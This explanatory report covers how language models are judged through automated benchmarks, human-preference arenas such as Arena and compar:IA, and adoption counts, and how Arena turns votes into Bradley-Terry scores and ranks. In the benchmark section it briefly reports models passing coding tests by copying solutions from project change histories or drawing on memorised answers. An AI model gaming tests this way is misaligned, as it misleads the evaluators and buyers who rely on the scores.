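# Human preference arenas and adoption signals as a complement to automated benchmarks of language models

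## What benchmarks, preference arenas and adoption counts measure

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to answer a request, called a prompt. Companies and research groups have released hundreds of these models, and anyone choosing one for a particular job has to decide what evidence to trust. For example, an insurer that wants a model to summarise claim files and draft letters to customers cannot try every model on its own files. It starts instead with published benchmark scores, rankings from arenas where people vote on answers, and figures for how widely people use each model.

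An automated benchmark is a fixed set of tasks whose answers are graded by a program, an answer key or another model. The result is usually the percentage of tasks the model got right. A preference arena is a website where people put a prompt to two anonymous models, compare the answers and vote, and the operator turns the votes into a ranking. An adoption signal is any count of how much people take up a model. Examples include downloads, likes and stars on the sites where developers share models and code, as well as returning users, survey answers and the number of tokens a model processes. A token is roughly a short word or part of one, and companies count and bill model use in tokens. Download counts exist only for models with open weights, which are models whose parameters anyone can download and run.

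A benchmark score is evidence of capability, that the model can do certain kinds of tasks when they are set in a certain form. An arena rank is evidence of preference, since it records which answers people liked, and adoption signals are evidence of popularity. The insurer needs evidence of fitness for use, meaning that a model does this job on these files, at an acceptable cost and error rate and within the rules on customer data. A model could do well on all the public evidence and still overlook the exclusion clause on page 40 of a policy.

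In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, an article accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, Ganhotra (2026) observes that AI labs promote new models with coding benchmark scores and that companies use the same scores to decide which tools to buy. He thinks many of those scores do not deserve that trust.

### Why benchmark scores came to seem insufficient

Benchmarks cost little to run and anyone can repeat them, which is partly why they remain the most common way to evaluate models, according to *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that describes the largest preference arena. Their weaknesses took longer to become clear, and most of them have appeared in SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill.

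SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from a real issue, which is a bug report or request that someone filed on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the repair, and writes a change. A program then runs tests that the model has not seen, and the model passes only if the changed code passes all of them. OpenAI published the set in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older benchmark. Three reviewers from a pool of 93 software developers vetted each task, according to *SWE-bench Verified* by the research group Epoch AI. Model makers soon quoted their scores on it routinely.

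OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct repair did not need. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions, so a working repair that gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the task description did not mention.

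The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks. It comes to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full 500, which is well above the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI had estimated earlier. If the other 418 tasks are all sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months before. Researchers call this saturation: the leading models all score near the maximum the test allows, and the remaining differences between them mean little.

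More worryingly, some models passed faulty tasks anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter that the issue does not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning supplied it by drawing on the software's later release notes. OpenAI then used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original human repair, or the exact wording of the task, for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification code. This is called contamination, meaning that test items and their answers have leaked into the models' training text. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training. OpenAI competes on this benchmark, so it is hardly a neutral judge,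 but the finding counts against its own model as much as its rivals'.

OpenAI had recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but its *Separating signal from noise* withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. About 30% of the tasks were flawed, as the technology news site The Decoder reported in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models were copying solutions from the projects' change histories.

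A buyer cannot easily tell which scores have this problem. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no detection method reliable across all forms of contamination. Landgrebe and Smith are declared sceptics about AI, but here they are reporting other people's findings. Ganhotra proposes that every published coding leaderboard include an audit trail, with checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. This would help buyers who read the audits. Epoch AI has also started to audit benchmarks, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026).

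Careful benchmark builders can fix leaks and bad tests, at some expense, by writing new tasks and keeping them private. They have a harder time testing requests that have no answer key, which people often make to chatbots. The insurer's letter to a customer could be good in many ways, and a program that checks for set words or facts will miss most of them.

### From Chatbot Arena to Arena

LMSYS, a research collective with roots at the University of California, Berkeley, built its arena in response to this difficulty. *Chatbot Arena* (2023) presented the first results about a week after the arena's launch in April. The post argued that it is very hard to write a program that grades open-ended answers, and that evaluators usually have to rely on people comparing answers in pairs. LMSYS had put nine models on a public website and collected about 4,700 votes between 24 April and 1 May. Its own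 model, Vicuna-13B, came first with a score of 1169, and Stability AI's StableLM came last with 858.

Chiang and colleagues later explained the design by classifying evaluations by whether their questions are fixed or fresh, and whether answers are judged against a key or by preference. MMLU, a well-known set of multiple-choice questions, has fixed questions and an answer key, while weekly programming contests have fresh questions and a key. MT-Bench has fixed questions and uses a model to approximate human preferences. Chatbot Arena combines fresh prompts from its visitors with their own preferences. Fresh prompts make it less likely that a model has memorised the test, and voting removes the need for an answer key, but nobody checks whether the preferred answer is correct.

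The project grew quickly and changed its name twice. By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people on more than 50 models. In September 2024 it moved to its own website, lmarena.ai. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) explains that it was time for the project to "graduate and stand on its own." It became a company called LMArena in April 2025, according to The Next Web (2026), and now sells evaluations as well as publishing rankings. It took its present name, Arena, on 28 January 2026. Earlier papers and articles use the older names for the same service.

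On 22 November 2026, the text ranking of Arena (2026) was based on 9,241,799 votes, nearly 2,000 times as many as in the first week. It covered 427 models, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top. All nine founding models are still on the list, between ranks 393 and 427, and their order has barely changed since 2023: only Alpaca and OpenAssistant, third and fourth among the nine, have swapped places. This suggests that the first 4,700 votes ranked the models reliably, at least where the gaps between them were large. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because LMArena retires models that the public can no longer use, so most of the later votes must concern other models.

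LMArena (2026) announced in January that its community had cast 50 million votes since the previous May, but those votes covered images, video, web development and search as well as text. Less than a fifth of them can count toward the text ranking, so that ranking's own vote count is more useful than the total to a buyer who wants a model to write letters.

Most of Arena's competitors cover narrower subjects. The company Arcada Labs runs Design Arena, where 2.2 million users have compared websites, games and 3D models, according to the blog post *Elo Driven Development*. The French culture ministry set up compar:IA for French speakers, and the Allen Institute for AI built SciArena for questions about scientific papers.

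### How far the public evidence is from fitness for use

The evaluation group METR has tested the gap between capability and use on SWE-bench Verified. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) (a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code), it paid four active maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects to review AI-written repairs that the automatic grader had marked as correct. The maintainers would have rejected many of them. The panel was small, and the three projects supply only 95 of the 500 tasks, although METR found those tasks representative of the full set in how often models pass them. The result is telling because the benchmark is unusually close to real work, since its tasks are actual issues from projects like the ones these people maintain. Few buyers, and certainly not the insurer, will find a benchmark that close to their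 own job.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that preference rankings measure how persuasive typical users find answers to typical questions, not how well models perform long tasks with consequences. "Persuasive" seems too strong, since Chiang and colleagues found that ordinary Arena visitors' votes agreed well with experts' judgments. The point about long tasks is harder to answer, because conversations in Chiang and colleagues' data up to January 2024 averaged 1.3 turns, so most voters judged a single reply. Arena no longer treats preference as enough. In July 2026 it launched a ranking that also accounts for factual accuracy, and in October it launched an index of whether models that carry out tasks for users stick to what those users intended.

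Of the three measures, adoption counts are the least closely tied to quality, because people choose models for many reasons, including price. In Arena's November ranking, Claude Fable 5.1 at its highest setting scores 1,502 and costs 46 cents for the median task, while MiMo-V2.6-Pro scores 1,481 and costs about one cent. A company with millions of short, simple tasks might sensibly choose the cheaper model, which would raise that model's token count without improving its answers. A model whose maker keeps the weights private has no download count, so downloads can't be used to compare it with an open one.

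## How an arena collects a vote

Suppose an employee of the insurer wants to compare how models break bad news. She goes to Arena's website and asks for a polite letter telling a customer that his policy does not cover flood damage. Two letters appear side by side, without the names of the models that wrote them. She votes for the one she would rather send, and the site then shows her the names. This comparison is one battle. The procedure has changed little since LMSYS opened the site in 2023.

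### One battle, step by step

The box where a voter types a prompt starts empty. In its 2024 paper, LMSYS explained that it preset no prompts because it wanted varied ones that reflected real use. It expected free access to the models to attract users.

The site then picks two models and sends the prompt to both. LMSYS had voters compare answers instead of scoring them because it is hard to get a large crowd to apply the same grading standard. Two people may give the same answer a seven and a nine out of ten, but each can still say which of two answers they prefer.

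Arena withholds the models' names so that a company's reputation does not sway the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count toward the rankings. Visitors can also choose two models and compare them with the names visible, but Arena keeps those votes for research and leaves them out of the rankings.

If neither letter is clearly better, the employee can ask for a change, such as a warmer tone, and the same two models reply again. Once she votes, the site picks a new pair of models for her next prompt, even in the same chat, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*.

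LMSYS added "tie" and "both are bad" buttons for voters who cannot choose. The second matters to a buyer because a ranking only compares models with one another, so the top model could still write letters that the insurer would never send. Ties are harder to interpret. Arenas usually adjust both models' ratings after a draw, but Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, question what such a vote means. Two models may tie because they are equally good, or because the request was so easy that almost any model could have handled it.

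Arena may publish conversations in research datasets or share them with model makers, after removing details that identify the user. It advises visitors to leave out sensitive information. The employee can therefore ask for a letter to an invented customer but should not paste in a real claim file, even though the insurer most needs to test models on real files.

### Which models meet, and when Arena lists them

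Arena picks the two models only partly at random. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026, requires at least one model in every battle to be public and at least 20% of battles to be between public models only. A model counts as public if people can download its weights, use it through a programming interface (API) with published prices, or reach it through a widely available service such as ChatGPT. The others are unreleased models, which their makers test under anonymous labels.

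The first rule means that every vote carries some information about a model people can use. The second is a fairly weak guarantee, since it allows up to 80% of battles to include an unreleased model, and the policy gives no figure for how many do. Our employee may well find that the letter she liked came from a codenamed model she cannot buy.

Public models usually have an equal chance of selection, but Arena raises the chance for new models, which need votes quickly, and for those near the top, which visitors presumably enjoy trying. It corrects for this when it calculates scores. Selection was also uneven on the early site, because LMSYS concentrated votes on models of similar strength, which are the hardest to rank against each other. In its data up to January 2024, GPT-4 Turbo was paired 3,053 times with Claude 2.1 and only 106 times with the smallest Llama 2 model.

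A model joins the ranking once its rating has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes and typically more. With 1,000 votes, a model that wins half its battles still has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way on its win rate, and many neighbouring models differ by less than that. Most models now have far more votes. The November text ranking averages over 20,000 per listed model, though vote counts differ widely between old and new models.

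Once Arena starts testing a public model, it will not pause or stop the test, and it publishes the score at the end. The maker cannot withdraw the model because the early votes look bad. The maker must also keep the model's API open for at least 30 days after launch, or Arena takes the model off the ranking. Arena can later retire a model from battles, for example when a newer version replaces it or when several companies offer cheaper models that are strictly better. It publishes a list of retired models.

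The policy lets the maker choose the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. This matters to buyers because an insurer that buys the same model through the API will write its own instructions, and the letters may then read quite differently from the ones people voted for.

### Which votes Arena discards

Not every vote counts toward the ranking. In the early days, LMSYS dropped conversations that contained the names of models or companies, such as "Claude" or "OpenAI". This keyword search was an imprecise way to protect anonymity, since it also caught requests to summarize the news about OpenAI. LMSYS also ran prompts through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged about 3% of requests as unsafe.

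Arena has since added more precise filters, each dated in its *Leaderboard Changelog*. On 14 July 2025 it strengthened its checks for identity leaks and duplicates. An identity leak occurs when a user asks something like "What is your name?" and the answer reveals which model wrote it. Arena now uses a language model to label conversations in which the user tries to identify a model, and discards them along with associated conversations. Less than 4% of votes were labelled this way.

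The duplicate filter removes more, around 10% of all votes. Arena counts how often each exact prompt appears and treats the most frequent 0.5% of prompts as over-represented. It keeps a limited number of battles for each of these and discards the rest. This stops a popular riddle or a one-word greeting from dominating the ranking, although some prompts are common because many people need the answer.

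Google's image model, nicknamed "nano-banana", drew many new visitors to Arena, and some of them asked for pictures in chats where the models could only write. A vote between two failed attempts at a picture is weak evidence of how well either model writes. Arena began removing such requests from its vision ranking, which covers questions about images, on 2 September 2025 and from its text ranking on 8 September.

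On 17 September, Arena started to discard votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns, meaning people who seem to vote arbitrarily instead of judging the answers. This filter is the hardest to assess because the changelog entry includes neither the statistical test nor the number of votes removed. On 4 October, Arena made a smaller fix and began removing battles between a model and itself, which could occur when Arena briefly ran the same model through two connections.

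Arena had not applied all these filters evenly. On 13 January 2026 it announced a new data pipeline that applied them more consistently to all votes, and it extended the duplicate filter to the rankings for generated images and video. The rankings barely moved, which suggests the uneven filtering had distorted them little. Arena warned, however, that models with few votes might see larger changes.

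Arena occasionally drops votes by date. On 12 July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four rankings, including those for code and documents, using only votes from 1 July onward. The model had been on most of those rankings since 10 June, and Arena's entry on the change gives no reason for excluding the earlier votes.

Arena has published its ranking code and releases a fraction of its data, which it says lets anyone audit the leaderboard. The released data is enough to test the method, but outsiders can't use it to check how well the filters worked on the unreleased votes.

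### Battles inside ordinary chats

Many people visit Arena to chat with a single model of their choice in its direct mode, not to vote. For years, nothing in that mode affected the rankings. At the end of February 2026, Arena told users that battles might occasionally appear in direct chats. It was converting 10% of direct-chat sessions into battles between two randomly chosen models. After voting, the user returns to the direct chat.

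These votes have counted toward the rankings since 12 May 2026, and Arena said it would gradually add the ones it had collected since March. Its FAQ still says direct mode has no voting.

The change brought in more votes each day, so the rankings settle faster. It also changed what people vote on, because battles in direct chats start partway through a conversation and their prompts tend to be longer and harder, with more coding and more detailed instructions. These votes are probably more representative of office work. An insurance employee who has spent ten minutes revising a letter will judge the next draft differently from a visitor who typed one question out of curiosity.

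These votes have drawbacks, though. Arena found two new biases in them and added corrections. It also ignores battles that the user skips, so every vote it counts from a direct chat is a clear preference for one answer. A user who finds both answers useless can only skip, so the ranking doesn't reflect that dissatisfaction. The mix of prompts also changed in mid-2026, so any shift in an older model's score since then may come partly from the new prompts, even if the model is the same.

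### How other arenas collect votes

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, had put battles inside ordinary chats five months before Arena's experiment. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes an in-house chat application that occasionally asks users to compare an answer from the model they are using with one from a challenger. Users can decline only before the answers appear, so their decision cannot depend on the answers. Those who accept can choose either answer, "both good" or "both bad", and the conversation continues from the winner.

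Only verified users can take part in Showdown, with one account each. They are unpaid but get free access to models that would otherwise cost hundreds of dollars a month, a Scale manager said in Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). Because Scale knows who they are, it can rank models separately by voters' country, age, education and language (Gu, *Introducing SEAL Showdown*, 2025), which an anonymous website can't easily do.

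France's compar:IA requires much less of visitors, who can start without an account once they tick a box agreeing to the reuse of their data. The site suggests prompts, but Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, report that visitors use them for less than 6% of queries. The site shows the models' names along with an estimate of the energy each answer used.

Some of its battles are less blind than others. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 French-language votes for one answer over the other. The site had paired the models at random for 72% of these votes, but for 19% the voters had picked both models themselves. Those voters were not told which model wrote which answer, but someone familiar with both models could often have guessed.

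Design Arena collects five votes from one visitor on each prompt. According to Design Arena's *Methodology*, four anonymous models receive the same prompt and compete in a small tournament. After the first two battles, the winners face each other, the losers do the same, and a tie-breaker completes the order from first to fourth. These votes are less informative than five votes from five visitors, because one visitor's unusual taste in websites would affect all five. Design Arena weights every vote equally, does no filtering, and marks a model's result as preliminary until the model has had about 200 comparisons.

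TTS Arena, which compares computer-generated speech, is stricter about voters and prompts. According to TTS Arena's *Voting*, people must sign in to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, with an account at least 30 days old, and must listen to enough of each clip before they can vote. They can enter any text, but a vote counts toward the public ratings only if the text is an unaltered line from the arena's own pool. Because that pool is fixed, the ratings lack the fresh prompts that LMSYS valued highly.

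| Arena | Who votes | Whose prompts | Blind? | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Visitors to its site | The voter's own | Yes, until the vote | Rankings, ranking code and part of the data |
| compar:IA | The public, mostly French speakers, without accounts | The voter's own, with optional suggestions | Yes, though some voters choose the pair | Weekly ranking; open data on conversations, votes and reactions |
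| Scale AI's SEAL Showdown | Verified users of Scale's chat application | The voter's own, in the middle of a chat | Yes, during the comparison | Rankings, including by type of user, but no vote data |
| Design Arena | Visitors to its site | The voter's own | Yes, throughout the tournament | Rankings, win rates and its method |
| TTS Arena | Hugging Face users with accounts at least 30 days old | The site's pool, for votes that count | Yes, until the vote | Ratings |

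Scale, which runs Showdown, gives outsiders none of the preference data behind its rankings and holds back similar data for 60 days, so that model makers cannot tune their models to its voters. The French government's compar:IA publishes nearly everything, except for the roughly 5% of conversations in which its software detects personal data. This openness is more useful to a buyer. A French insurer, for example, could work out its own ranking from the votes on business and legal prompts, which it could not do with Showdown.

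compar:IA was still running in the autumn of 2026, when Zilinskas and Benavent's group described it as a working service and used data it had released in July. Showdown was active at least until May 2026, when the home page of Scale Labs, the company's research division, listed vote counts for recent models, including 45,500 for Claude Opus 4.6. Design Arena's site is live and offers a breakdown of requests from the past 30 days, although the log of model changes in Design Arena's *Changelog* ends in October 2025. TTS Arena's rules are undated, so they do not settle whether people still vote there.

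The current state of the image arena run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis is also unclear. *Image Generators in the Arena* describes it when it covered only 14 models, which the firm had chosen partly for their "industry significance." Anyone who had voted at least 30 times could see a ranking based only on their own votes, which could be more useful than the public ranking to a buyer with particular tastes.

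## How votes become a score and a rank

Arena needs a ranking method that accounts for the strength of each model's opponents and can compare two models that have never been paired. Models face different opponents, and on the early site some pairings occurred nearly thirty times as often as others. If the ranking only counted how often each model won, a model paired mostly with weak opponents would look strong.

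### From votes to strengths

Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor one positive number, its strength, and assumes that any two competitors win against each other in proportion to their strengths. A model of strength 3 should win three out of four battles against a model of strength 1. To keep the strengths positive, statisticians write them as powers of the constant e (about 2.718), so model A has strength e^a and model B has e^b. The chance that A wins is then

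P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Dividing the top and bottom by e^a gives the second form. Only the difference between a and b matters, so adding the same number to every model's value changes no prediction. The formula also makes odds multiply. Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 battles, odds of 1.5 to 1, and B beats C equally often. The predicted odds that A beats C are then 2.25 to 1, or a 69% chance, even if A and C have never been compared.

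Real votes never fit this neatly, so Arena looks for the strengths that fit them best overall, by a method called maximum likelihood. For any set of strengths, the formula gives a probability for each vote in the record, and a computer searches for the set that makes the whole record most probable. It does this by maximising a sum over all battles:

y × log(p) + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)

Here y is 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost, and p is the predicted chance that it would win. Arena points out that this is a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Each battle is a row of data with +1 for one model, −1 for its opponent and 0 for all the others, and the fitted coefficients are the values a, b and so on. At the best fit, each model's predicted number of wins against the opponents it faced equals its actual number of wins.

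The formula doesn't allow for ties, so Arena counts each one as half a win and half a loss. Regression also makes it easy to add terms, which Arena uses to correct for the length and formatting of answers. If every pair of models met equally often, the ranking would match a ranking by average win rate. Voting theorists call this method the Borda count, and copied entries can distort it.

### Why Arena gave up chess ratings

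Many articles still call Arena scores Elo ratings, after the system that chess federations use. LMSYS did use Elo when it launched the site. Both systems predict the chance of a win from the difference between two ratings, but they calculate the ratings differently. Elo changes a player's rating after each game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

K sets how far one game can move a rating. With K at 32, a player who beats an equal gains 16 points, because the result was 1 and the expected result was 0.5. Recent games count for more than old ones, which suits chess because players improve and decline. This weighting also means that the same games in a different order produce different ratings.

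LMSYS found that its ratings varied considerably under this method. It tried different values of K, then shuffled the votes into 1,000 different orders and calculated ratings for each. This gave stable scores, but the confidence intervals from the same shuffles were too wide. In December 2023, with more than 130,000 votes on over 40 models, it switched to Bradley-Terry. Its reasons were that, unlike in chess, the operator has the complete record of battles and can fit all the ratings at once, and most models do not change after release. The average scores and the order of the models barely changed, but the intervals now properly showed that newer models with fewer votes had less certain scores.

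The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) partly supports this decision. It found that Elo rankings depended heavily on the settings people chose. But it also found that Bradley-Terry was accurate only when models had similar numbers of comparisons, and warned that a new model could look stronger than it was. The most consistent method was Glicko, a rating system used in some e-sports. Buyers can guard against inflated early scores by also checking the confidence interval.

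### What a gap in scores means

The fitted values are small decimals, so Arena stretches them into numbers that look like chess ratings. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, give the multiplier as 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10, or about 174. Arena adds 1,000 and then shifts all the scores together so that a reference model has a set score. That model was Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114, according to Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*. A score of 1,500 therefore means nothing by itself. The gap between two scores converts into an expected win rate:

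win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap / 400))

Small gaps between models take many votes to establish. For two equal models, the win rate after n battles has a standard error, or typical random error, of 50 percentage points divided by the square root of n. Near an even contest, one percentage point of win rate is worth about 6.95 points of score. The standard error of a score is therefore roughly 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, or about 11 points at 1,000 votes and 3.5 points at 10,000. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the score of a model with 1,000 votes could be 20 points too high or too low.

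| Gap in Arena score | Expected win rate of the higher model | Votes each model needs before the gap stands out from chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 51.4% | about 9,250 |
| 20 points | 52.9% | about 2,300 |
| 50 points | 57.1% | about 370 |
| 100 points | 64.0% | about 90 |

The last column applies the rule at 95% confidence to two models with equal numbers of votes. Large gaps can be detected with very few votes, while small ones take thousands and have little practical importance.

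On 22 November 2026, the top ten models in Arena's text ranking scored between 1,501 and 1,527 points. The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, should therefore beat the tenth model, Claude Opus 4.7, in 53.7% of battles, with ties counted as half. If the insurer's staff voted like Arena's visitors, they would prefer the leader's letter in about 54 of 100 pairs of letters. Even Granite 4.1 8B, a small model 222 points below the leader, should win more than one in five battles against it.

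### How certain a rank is

The top ten were even closer in early September, when 15 points separated first place from tenth. That gap corresponds to a 52% win rate for the first-place model against the tenth. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by a Chinese technology news site, lists the scores with their intervals and vote counts.

| Rank | Model | Score | Votes | Best rank its interval allows |
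|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5 | 1,507 ± 5 | 27,189 | 1 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1,505 ± 4 | 72,099 | 1 |
| 3 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1,504 ± 11 | 2,906 | 1 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1,502 ± 4 | 60,103 | 1 |
| 5 | Muse Spark 1.2 (xHigh) | 1,499 ± 10 | 3,240 | 1 |
| 6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,498 ± 3 | 76,015 | 2 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,494 ± 4 | 61,238 | 3 |
| 8 | Gemini 3.8 Flash (High) | 1,494 ± 9 | 5,125 | 1 |
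| 9 | Claude Opus 5 (High) | 1,493 ± 5 | 35,174 | 3 |
| 10 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 1,492 ± 5 | 24,064 | 4 |

Arena publishes a raw rank, which is a model's place in the list, and a rank spread, which runs from the best to the worst rank the model could plausibly have. The best rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above the model's interval. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of the model's interval. The last column applies this rule to the rounded figures in the table. Six of the ten models could have been first, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is listed eighth. Claude Fable 5.1, with under 3,000 votes, could have been anywhere from first to tenth or lower.

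Two models can differ even when their intervals overlap. If two scores are 8 points apart and each has an interval of ±5, the intervals overlap, but a direct test would find the difference significant. Arena's rule is therefore cautious, which suits a buyer who might read too much into the difference between third and fifth place.

The 347 rule roughly matches some of the published intervals. It predicts ±13 for Claude Fable 5.1, where Arena reported ±11, and ±9.5 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, where Arena reported ±9. (Arena describes the score multiplier as 400, but with that multiplier and strengths in powers of e, these intervals would be more than twice as wide.) The rule is less accurate for models with many votes. It predicts ±2.5 for Claude Opus 4.6 at its high setting, where Arena reported ±4. Part of the difference probably comes from how Arena weights battles.

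Since July 2025, Arena has given each battle less weight the more often its pairing appears, because popular and long-established models have far more battles than new or retired ones. This stops the most frequent pairings from dominating the fit, but it makes the scores less certain, and Arena warned that wider intervals would produce more ties. Until then, Arena had calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which means refitting the scores many times, each time on thousands of votes drawn at random from the record. It now uses a formula that gives almost the same intervals with much less computing.

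Both features are in Arena-Rank, the free software package that produces the rankings. LMArena says the package runs over 30 times faster than the earlier code. It can fit any record of wins and losses, including basketball seasons, so the insurer could use it on votes from its own staff.

A model can drop in rank without getting worse. Claude Fable 5 fell from first in early September to sixth on 22 November because Google, Meta and Anthropic had added stronger models. Its score fell by only three points. Some changes in order are meaningless. For the week ending 22 November, IT之家 put Claude Fable 5.2 seventh and Claude Opus 4.6 eighth, while Arena's page from that date lists them in the opposite order.

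### Where the assumptions fail

The intervals account only for random variation in which votes were collected. Their calculation assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes the voting correctly, including that each language model has one fixed strength.

Companies can change a model without changing its name. LMSYS combined the votes for all versions of GPT-4 until it switched methods in 2023. When it separated two versions, the March one scored 1,201 and the June one 1,152, a gap that implies a 57% win rate for the March version. This did not prove that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse. LMSYS noted that its voters might have changed over the summer, and that the March version had never been compared with the newer models. LMSYS put the March version back on the site, and after 1,000 new votes it was still doing well.

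A model's strength also depends on the task. In the September lists, Kimi K3 was 12th overall and 6th for coding. Arena therefore fits separate scores for some kinds of request, but a model still has only one score within each ranking.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tested the one-score assumption on Arena's data and found that it breaks down for similar models, such as siblings from one family. The same score gap corresponds to different odds for siblings than for unrelated models. Voters may disagree about the traits that siblings share, or the similarity of the two answers may itself affect the vote, and the votes are not enough to tell which. The win rates in the table above are therefore only rough for a buyer choosing between two versions of one model.

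The model also rules out cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because no single list of scores can represent them. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* reports that more flexible models, which allow cycles, were barely better at predicting new Arena votes, so cycles don't seem to be the main problem with giving each language model a single score.

Ties are a bigger problem because they are so common. In the battles that *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analysed, 18.7% of votes were ties and another 17.0% were "both are bad". Tang and colleagues found that ties are mostly not evidence that the two models are equally good, which is what counting a tie as half a win assumes. How easy the question was and whether it had an objective answer predicted a tie better than how close the models' ratings were.

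Ties on easy questions make models look more alike than they are. If model A wins 60% of the battles in which voters choose a winner, the gap is 70 points. If 36% of all battles end in ties and each counts as half a win, A's overall win rate falls to 56% and the gap to about 45 points, though the order stays the same. Some statisticians extend the rating model to assume that voters choose a winner only when one answer is better by more than a certain margin.

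The evidence is mixed on how much ties distort the rankings. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) found that Bradley-Terry rankings did poorly when a large share of comparisons were ties. In a simulation with five text-writing models, however, the rankings still had a correlation of 0.8 with a ranking by average score when half the comparisons were ties. That simulation included too few models to say much about a list of 427 models.

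*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* reports that "both are bad" votes have also become more common. After accounting for changes in prompts, models and the website, it attributes the rest of the rise to voters' rising standards. If voters become harder to please, every model can disappoint them more often while all the scores stay the same.

### How few votes can change first place

Huang and colleagues asked how many votes someone would have to delete to change the leader, if they could choose which ones. Trying every set of votes would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models. They then removed the votes that contributed most to the leader's advantage, refitted the scores and checked whether the order had actually changed.

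Removing just two votes from an early Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 moved first place from one version of GPT-4 Turbo to another. In those votes, the originally second-placed version had lost to two much weaker models, Vicuna-13B, ranked 43rd, and StripedHyena, ranked 45th. Upsets like these have an unusually large effect because each vote moves the scores by the difference between the actual and predicted results, which is small when a loss is expected. Another AI model, asked to review the two votes, judged them untypical of what users would prefer. They may have been mistakes, or the two voters may have had unusual taste.

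In May 2026, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi extended the method in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*. They tested seven datasets and also measured the effect of adding votes or flipping them so that the loser became the winner. On the early Chatbot Arena votes, flipping three votes or adding nine was enough to change the leader.

| Source of the comparisons | Total | Drops needed (Huang and colleagues) | Drops needed (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) | Flips needed (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) |
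|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Vision Arena | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench, expert votes | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |
| Professional basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 |
| Men's professional tennis | 278 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Each number is an upper bound, because neither search is certain to find the smallest set that is enough. For WebDev Arena, 12 flips should have about the same effect as 24 drops, far fewer than the 179 reported, and Huang and colleagues found a set of only 18. The two teams may also have handled ties differently.

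These results are more alarming for first place than for the ranking as a whole. Basketball rankings are fragile too, even though the game results are not in doubt, which suggests that a close race at the top is enough to make a ranking fragile. MT-Bench was the most robust of the AI datasets, and Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert voters and carefully written questions helped. But it compared only six models, so there were fewer models with similar scores that could swap places.

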